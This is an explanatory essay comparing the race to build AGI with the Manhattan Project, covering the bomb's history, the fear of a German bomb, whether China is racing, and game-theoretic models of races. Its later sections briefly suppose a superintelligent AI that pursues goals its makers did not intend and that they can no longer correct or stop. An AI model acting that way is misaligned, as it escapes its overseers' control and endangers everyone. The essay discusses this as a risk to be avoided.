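# The AGI Race and the Making of the Atomic Bomb: Where the Comparison Holds and Where It Fails

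## What do people mean when they call AGI a new Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Several large companies are trying to build it, and politicians, company heads and scholars often call the effort a new Manhattan Project. Some mean this as encouragement and others as a warning.

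### The bomb, 1938 to 1949

In late 1938, the chemist Otto Hahn got a puzzling result from experiments with uranium in Berlin. According to the American Physical Society's *December 1938*, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over the Christmas holidays that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which physicists had thought impossible. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and neutrons. The neutrons can split further nuclei, and physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction might make a bomb.

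In the autumn of 1939 President Roosevelt learned that German scientists might already be racing to build an atomic bomb. American work stayed modest for the next two years, mostly in university laboratories. According to the US Energy Department's history *The Manhattan Project*, in 1942 the Army's Corps of Engineers took over what had become a construction enterprise, and scientists moved into a supporting role. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and put Leslie Groves, then a colonel, in charge the next month. Groves held that the war required scientists to get from laboratory to production in record time, even if that meant being less cautious than usual. In December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and within four weeks Roosevelt had approved full-scale plants.

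An atomic bomb needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), and making enough of it was an industrial job. The project built uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, while a laboratory led by J. Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people. On 16 July 1945 the Army exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer had code-named Trinity. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and devastated five square miles of the city. A plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

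The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than American intelligence analysts had expected. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that the analysts did not yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project.

### AGI and the companies building it

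Today's counterparts to Oak Ridge are frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of what they now sell is agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and choose their own actions without a human instruction for each. People who bring up the bomb are often thinking of superintelligence, a stage beyond AGI in which AI is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes experts and government officials who regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons.

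By December 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). AI also writes most of the leading companies' code, but it sometimes fails in strange ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The five best averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People can reasonably disagree about whether such systems already count as AGI.

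### Who draws the comparison

The best-known official version of the comparison is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, created in 2000, advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. All twelve members voted for the report, and its first recommendation, out of 32, was that Congress should set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first.

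They recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items needed for AI development. Under American defence-supply rules, a supplier must fill a DX-rated order before its other orders.

These are purchasing powers, with no equivalent of the Manhattan Project's Army district, closed towns or government-owned plants. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover, that it would work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. In the same answer he brought up the space race and the Apollo programme, which suggests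 that the Commission invoked the bomb mainly to convey scale and urgency.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's definition of AGI causes more trouble. It begins with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The Commission's *Recommendations* page has "usurp" instead of "surpass", and the press repeated it.) The second part describes superintelligence. Building an AI that matches a capable person is a different project, with different dangers, from building one that outdoes everyone at everything, and the recommendation doesn't make clear which one Congress was supposed to fund. Under the stricter part, a model that misreads simple pictures is not AGI, however good it is at mathematics. The Commission has still kept the definition, which its working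 paper *Two Loops* (2026) cites in the glossary.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the comparison on 28 February 2025, at Oak Ridge itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that he called for a "Manhattan Project 2", with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman present. *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, from the Nashville radio station WPLN, quotes him more fully as saying it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". The event they were visiting was more modest. Scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on research problems. Wright repeated the line on social media later in 2025, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*, and invoked the project again when the Department of Energy (2025) announced the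 Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science.

Others besides Wright and the Commission made the comparison. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government AGI project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. By September 2026, the nuclear comparison was ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the media, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Analysts have likened AI to more than fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons judges the bomb to be the dominant comparison.

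### A programme to copy, a race to fear, a danger to govern

People who agree that AGI is like the bomb can still want opposite things, because they take different conclusions from the history.

Wright and the Commission see the Manhattan Project as a success to repeat. The government chose a goal, gave it money and first call on supplies, and had a working bomb in under three years, and they think it should pursue AGI the same way. The problem is that private companies hold the technology for AI, whereas no company in 1942 was about to build an atomic bomb for the market. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, grants that a race to master AI is under way, but points out that the main actors, know-how and investment are all in the private sector, where companies are already spending heavily to win market share. Frontier companies already have the money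 and urgency that a crash programme would provide.

Kuiken would presumably answer that contracts with those companies were the whole idea. A government can also help with things that companies cannot easily arrange for themselves. At Oak Ridge, for example, Wright promised to promote nuclear power, chiefly to supply AI with electricity. This reply is sensible, but it reduces the lesson of 1942 to the idea that a government in a hurry can speed up construction, which we would know without the atomic bomb.

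Other writers think the American sprint for the bomb was a mistake. The Americans sprinted partly because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a sprint in June 1942, two months before the Manhattan Engineer District existed (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). On this reading, fear of a rival can lead careful people to build something terrible sooner than anyone had to. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why the bomb's makers kept going, and finds that their reasons sound "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. Tallarita concludes that superintelligence, if feasible at all, will very probably get built.

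The weak point here is the word "arms". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, although they accept it for military uses of AI. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy. This matters for the remedy. If two countries build bombs only out of fear of each other, then reassurance could in principle stop them both. It would do much less to stop companies that are also competing for customers. (Whether China is racing for AGI at all is a further question, and one of evidence.)

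People who want rules for AI also use the comparison. They argue that nuclear weapons could kill millions and governments eventually accepted treaties and inspections to contain them, so governments might do the same for AI. In 2023 Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Two years later Brockman stood beside Wright, so the same person can apparently accept more than one version of the comparison.

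AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a store of it, but anyone with access to a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them. Governments after 1945 had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and they have no similar shared picture of what AI might do. Gibbons cites two experts who find no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful system that can be improved. Some defenders of inspection would track advanced chips instead, since chips are physical and few firms can make them.

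Tooze's criticism in *Against historic normalization* (2026) bears on all of these uses. Tooze argues that people reach for the Manhattan Project when they are uncertain, and that it comforts them because they know how it turned out: the bomb worked and the Cold War ended. They talk about the project more readily than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is a fair description of Wright's speech, but it is less true of the people who fear a race, since they have something like a wrecked city in mind.

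### What scholars have made of it

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed what scholars had learned from the nuclear case. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works on AI that used terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace", and then followed up their reference lists. Hatz looked for works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. The final set of 43 excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

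These rules make sense for a collection of lessons. They also tend to screen out a scholar who thinks the comparison worthless and stops there, so the 43 works are no guide to how many scholars find it useful. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- the early years of a transformative technology, including the scientists' attempts at secrecy before 1945 and the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control
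- international security, where writers adapt ideas such as deterrence (preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing)
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model and the favourite target
- safety regulation at home, which borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations, and from aviation and medicines too

The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic and the least related to the bomb. A nuclear power station is a commercial product with a known purpose and a regulator, so it resembles a company's AI model more than anything at Los Alamos did.

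The repeatedly cited differences are that AI is software while nuclear technology is physical, that AI progresses much faster, that private industry dominates it where governments controlled early nuclear work, that outsiders can hardly monitor it, and that the world has not agreed on its risks as it did on nuclear risks after Hiroshima. This list leaves out that an AI agent picks its own steps, and may pick some that nobody ordered, while a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it.

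Critics usually take differences like these as grounds for dropping the comparison. Hatz makes a good but limited argument for keeping it. A comparison can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War's mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. It can make radical proposals respectable again, since serious people in the 1940s did consider giving the bomb up to an international body. It can also show what will not work. If a policy succeeded with uranium but would fail with software, we can learn from finding out why, and that lesson is available only because the two cases differ.

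Hatz is defending careful scholars, and that defence does not cover the Commission, because Hatz accepts that copying a policy from one field to another requires close similarity between them. An analogy can make bold ideas respectable, but the name "Manhattan Project" can do this for a race as easily as for a treaty. There was also only one Manhattan Project, so nobody can check which of its features produced the result.

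It is therefore more useful to ask which conclusion someone is drawing from the bomb, and whether it depends on a feature that AGI lacks, than to make a long list of similarities and differences, which settles very little. The Commission concludes that a government programme is the way to get there first. In 1942 that conclusion depended on there being nobody else to do the work, which is no longer the case.

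The comparison can also serve as a warning that secrecy will not protect a lead for long. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study is among Hatz's 43, looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos would leak its key ideas to rivals. This argument requires only people who know secrets and a competitor who wants them, and AGI has both. Theft may even be easier now, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants after it stole the designs.

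## Were the bomb's makers in a race, and are AGI's?

The bomb's makers started work because they feared a German bomb, although the spies at Los Alamos worked for the Soviet Union. By the time the makers could be sure that no German bomb was coming, the American one was months from completion. Many people who warn against an AGI race have this episode in mind.

### How the fear started the work

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. After the discovery of fission in Berlin, secrecy looked hopeless, and Szilard turned to Albert Einstein, whose name would get a president's attention. Szilard most likely wrote the letter Einstein signed, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

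Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. He thought a bomb was conceivable but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for a trusted go-between for the physicists and the administration, a supply of ore, and money for university laboratories, from private donors if necessary. These requests fell far short of a crash programme, and Roosevelt didn't start one in response. The historian James Hershberg, in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *James Hershberg's Interview*, says that Roosevelt appointed a committee with little staff or money, which did virtually nothing for two years.

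The stronger argument came from England. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that about a pound of separated uranium-235 would make a bomb. (Otto Frisch was the same physicist who had worked out fission with Lise Meitner; Rudolf Peierls was a fellow refugee in Birmingham.) They doubted that Britain would want to use such a weapon, since it would kill large numbers of civilians. They wanted it built anyway, for these reasons:

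1. The relevant physics was in print, so Germany might already be building a bomb.
2. Britain would struggle to find out, because a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention.
3. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one.
4. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany had the bomb.

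Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the same bomb, and said it was quite possible that nobody had. Their argument depended only on there being a capable enemy, no good way to check on his progress, and a penalty for starting late. They also suggested how to check, by watching German uranium purchases and the whereabouts of the chemist Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best separation method.

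Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that Frisch and Peierls seriously underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, and that by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of American electricity. A German plant on that scale would have been much harder to hide than Frisch and Peierls supposed, although German intelligence apparently never noticed Oak Ridge.

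The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, whose report in the summer of 1941 greatly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Roosevelt approved a serious effort that October.

### What Germany was doing

American fear peaked in mid-1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out that Compton had no intelligence to support this and had assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also convenient for Compton, who wanted the American work to go faster.

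That same month Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist of the German project, told a military delegation that he was sceptical. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to that meeting. The German army had already decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and had passed it to a civilian council. Reactor experiments continued. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear budget, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

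How close Germany came to building a bomb is still in dispute. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, considers German and American work comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began to invest massively and the war started to cripple German research. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never had a bomb programme to abandon. Nobody there had worked out how a bomb would function, something Frisch and Peierls did in a few days, and Heisenberg gave the explosive half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. They think a few plutonium bombs were just about possible if Germany had started an aggressive project by mid-1940.

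Walker has written that whether the Germans tried to build atomic bombs depends on what "try" means, because the state never made the industrial effort but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues deny that the scientists worked that hard. On both accounts, Germany had no industrial project for the Americans to race against from mid-1942, when the Americans began to build in earnest.

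They found this out slowly. Wellerstein sees no single moment when the Allies knew, only growing confidence:

- By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. It could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily and saw no sign of industrial plants.
- In January 1944 Groves answered that he could not treat this as final while definite possibilities pointed the other way.
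- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few congressmen that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same men that it *had been* in one.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the advancing troops to seize German papers and physicists, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.
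- Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German materials and scientists.

Other clues to the state of the German project were easier to get. Popp and colleagues count about 500 German publications on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the German journals in the first years of the war and was reassured to find no sign of a crash programme. Robert Oppenheimer noticed a revealing German paper in March 1944, but warned that it might be a deliberate deception. A spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported the German decision at the time, although *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* concedes that the claim is thinly documented.

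No spy could have met Groves's standard of proof during the war. Groves had good reason to set it high when the enemy was Hitler, but such a high standard also meant that no finding about Germany would slow the project.

### Why nearly everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, when it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers produced a dossier that made him out to be a spy. He could refute it, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve. According to Wellerstein, he was the only one who left.

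Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would leave the debate over using the bomb until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded all of these as scientists with a social conscience, and considered them a minority. He thought the majority were content to let other people decide what happened to their work.

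The bomb's purpose had meanwhile changed. Rotblat told the nuclear-policy researcher Arjun Makhijani that the scientists had never had any idea of using it against Japan. But in June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, was already telling Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan were the target. The project had also grown very large. Its workforce peaked in mid-1944, just as Stimson was referring to the race with Germany in the past tense, and Popp and colleagues say that its momentum was immense by then. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* notes that the work did not slow after Hitler's defeat. The Army tested its plutonium device ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

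Some of this was defensible, since people were still dying in the Pacific war. But the project had begun as a response to the threat of a German bomb, and by then its makers had enough other reasons to continue without that threat.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Few people doubt that China competes with the United States in AI. Its companies make the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and these are some months behind the leading American models. The main dispute is whether China is racing to build superintelligence in the hope of gaining a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

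The case that China is sprinting toward AGI rests on official plans, investment and statements by company heads. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* presents China as a contender for AGI dominance, backed by the AI+ initiative, Made in China 2025 and the 14th Five-Year Plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment (roughly $140 billion) and a Reuters report that Beijing has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek has described AGI as its aim since 2023. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence, and the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

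The plans are the weakest part of this evidence. Made in China 2025 is a manufacturing policy from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and AI+ is mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services. A government could want both without any interest in superintelligence. The bank's money could pay for spreading AI or for building superintelligence, and a state may keep its engineers at home to protect ordinary trade secrets. The company statements are stronger evidence because they show that people in China are trying to build AGI, though Alibaba's ambitions shouldn't be taken for the Chinese government's, any more than OpenAI's should be taken for the US government's.

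On the other side, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes Chinese strategy as long-term development, in contrast to Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), did not think that a race to AGI was under way at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their judgement is fairly recent, made after President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But it comes from a few Western scholars, two of whom had reached much the same view a year earlier, and a secret programme would not appear in published strategy.

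Restrictions on chip sales make it harder to tell whether there is a race. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips, reportedly in part to secure an American lead in AGI, while The Wire China found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI and keener on keeping American AI technology dominant worldwide. The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests that computing power no longer holds China back, now that Huawei's chips challenge Nvidia's there. If that overstates China's computing power, the restrictions are limiting what Chinese companies can train, regardless of what they want to train.

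If Chinese companies train fewer giant models than American ones, we can't easily tell whether they don't want to train more or aren't able to. Walker's difficulty with the word "try" applies here too.

At the end of 2026, China probably has several companies trying to build AGI and a government that has not made it an urgent national project. That is a far greater effort than Germany's to build a bomb in 1943, but a far smaller one than the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government could change its policy quickly, because it owns banks and directs industry.

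### Who promotes the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds that almost everyone promoting the stronger version of the story is Western, and that many of them benefit from it through investment, looser regulation and political influence.

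In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies and executives as power brokers in the supposed race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that paper, describes how the biggest companies have pressed the message in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". According to The Wire China, companies have used the message to ask for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

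A race can be real even if the people announcing it profit from saying so. Compton wanted a bigger American project, and his alarm helped his case. Yet Wellerstein thinks such fears were arguably reasonable up to 1942, because the two countries were in similar positions. Claims from interested parties should be checked against other evidence, and on China that evidence is mixed. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts key parts of the AGI-race narrative but still calls the competition real and the risks genuine. In one account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" that they were calculating every move to keep China from winning. They may have picked up the idea of a race from the companies, but they seem to have believed it.

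A defender of racing could also concede that China is not racing now and still rely on the argument Frisch and Peierls made in 1940. Applied to AGI, it is that China could start at any time, Washington might not notice, and a late American start might be fatal. I would not dismiss this argument, if only because nobody can refute it now, just as nobody could in 1940.

 

But the argument is weaker for AGI in two places. First, frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so outsiders can measure the gap between rivals, which nobody could do with Heisenberg's laboratory. Second, the argument assumes that the right answer to a rival's superintelligence is one of your own, which is doubtful if neither side can control what it builds. A sprint by one side may also start the race it was meant to win,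 which is why Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race.

### The race between companies

The race among American companies is much less in doubt. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the race to AGI that exists in practice is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

The Manhattan Project's contractors were not racing each other between 1942 and 1945. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford and Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, but both worked for the Army, and neither could beat the other to a bomb or sell one to anyone else. Groves wanted speed because he was worried about Germany and the length of the war.

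If a mission like Goudsmit's proved that China had no superintelligence project, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google under investors' scrutiny. Such proof would not end the race, but it would remove a popular argument for helping the companies.

The race between companies should in one respect be easier to slow than a race between states, because the main competitors are in one country and a single law could bind them all. But the standard objection to any such law is competition with China. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has argued against copyright rules on the ground that they would hurt America's chances against China. The claim that America is racing China thus helps to protect the race between companies from regulation, whether or not anyone intends it to.

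### Why people keep building

Some of the reasons that Tallarita found for the scientists' persistence carry over to AI companies better than others.

One argument is that the technology is inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb sooner or later, and he took sleeping pills for the next 28 years. Tallarita hears the same argument from AI developers. Germany complicates it, because German chemists discovered fission but their country built nothing close to a bomb. A discovery may be hard to prevent, but somebody has to decide to pay for the factories, and during the war only the United States and its partners did. The argument is stronger for AGI, because several companies are already funding the work and one could drop out without stopping the rest. Even so, it gives little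 reason to think AGI must arrive by a particular date.

The fear that an enemy will build the technology first has carried over almost unchanged from the bomb to AGI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. But a frontier company also has rivals nearby, and the argument "if we don't, they will" applies equally well to them.

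Tallarita also lists national prestige, citing the scholar Anne Harrington de Santana, who observed that nuclear weapons had become markers of national power. Prestige explains why states wanted bombs after 1945 better than it explains the secret work at Los Alamos. It fits Trump's remarks about winning AI but is a rather poor explanation of what motivates a company's engineers.

People can also describe a danger without really believing in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think this was likely to happen. Tallarita admits to the same failing about superintelligence. He has worried about it since 2015 but has not changed his life in any meaningful way. This disbelief probably exists inside AI companies too, though it is hard to measure.

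Curiosity and fear for one's career, two of the reasons Rotblat heard for staying, apply to AGI researchers too. The hope of ending a war sooner has no close equivalent, because AGI is not being built to end a war. Quitting also has a different effect now. When Rotblat quit, he stopped working on the bomb altogether and went into medical physics. A researcher who leaves a frontier AI company over safety can join a competitor or add one to the race by starting a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

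## Why might winning the race be no victory?

A bomb does nothing until its owner uses it, but the winners of a race to superintelligence might build a system that does not do what they intend and that they can no longer correct or stop. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, a problem called alignment. If alignment fails badly enough, it hardly matters which country or company came first. Grace (2026) concludes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

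### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

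A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to be less careful than the leader by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win with safety just under s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff, because success is worth 1. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). Holding back is at least as good when

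s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower's choice looks like this:

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Follower's payoff if it holds back |
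|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The follower gains from overtaking until the leader has cut its safety to 0.4. The leader then wins with a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Nobody in the model is mistaken or wants a disaster. Each team makes its best choice given what the other does, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

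At enmity 0.5, the winner of this race has an expected payoff of 0.4. If both teams had taken full precautions, the leader would have got 1 and the follower 0.5, so a team does better by coming second in a careful race than by winning this hasty one. This is no longer true at enmity 1, because the follower gets nothing if its rival succeeds.

Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it. Their most surprising result is that knowledge can do harm. The table shows the chances of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2:

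| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A team that knows neither has less to gain from doing so. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

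Frontier companies are closest to the bottom row, since they release models that their rivals can try. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy might sometimes help, but note that it makes trust harder to build. The kind of information matters. An inspector who confirms that a rival isn't building superintelligence calms a race, but one who reports that the rival is two months behind could make it worse.

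Nobody can measure c or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. If precautions sometimes sped a team up, for instance by preventing an accident that would have halted its project, the pressure to skimp on them would be weaker.

### The same race with an obedient product

Now suppose the product always obeys its owner, as in the bomb comparison. The winner gets 1 however careless it was, so precautions only slow a team down. Both teams drop them, the leader keeps its lead and wins, and there is no disaster. The winner's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1. Groves could trade caution for speed, as he did, without any risk that the finished bombs would act on their own.

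Even obedient weapons can trap the countries that build them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple version for nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
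| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off building, and the same goes for B. So both build and get −1, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say the AI race cannot stop usually have something like it in mind.

A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if it expects retaliation, it does better not to use them as long as the other side doesn't. But Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, argues that if the people who fear AGI are right, building it and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate afterwards. Ash concludes that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

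### How much danger would end the dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a different game, a trust dilemma:

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table has the two mixed cells the other way round, which fits their description only if B's payoff comes first.)

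Here A wants to race only if B races. If B refrains, A gets 10 by refraining too and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once each side believes the other will refrain, but mutual racing is also stable.

If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, refraining is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so refraining is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman say checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough. With these payoffs they are right, but they chose the 10 to illustrate the idea.

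*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, and doom −D, and let q be the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − q) − qD, which is less than 0 when q is greater than 1/(1 + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 10%. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if doom is no worse than losing the race.

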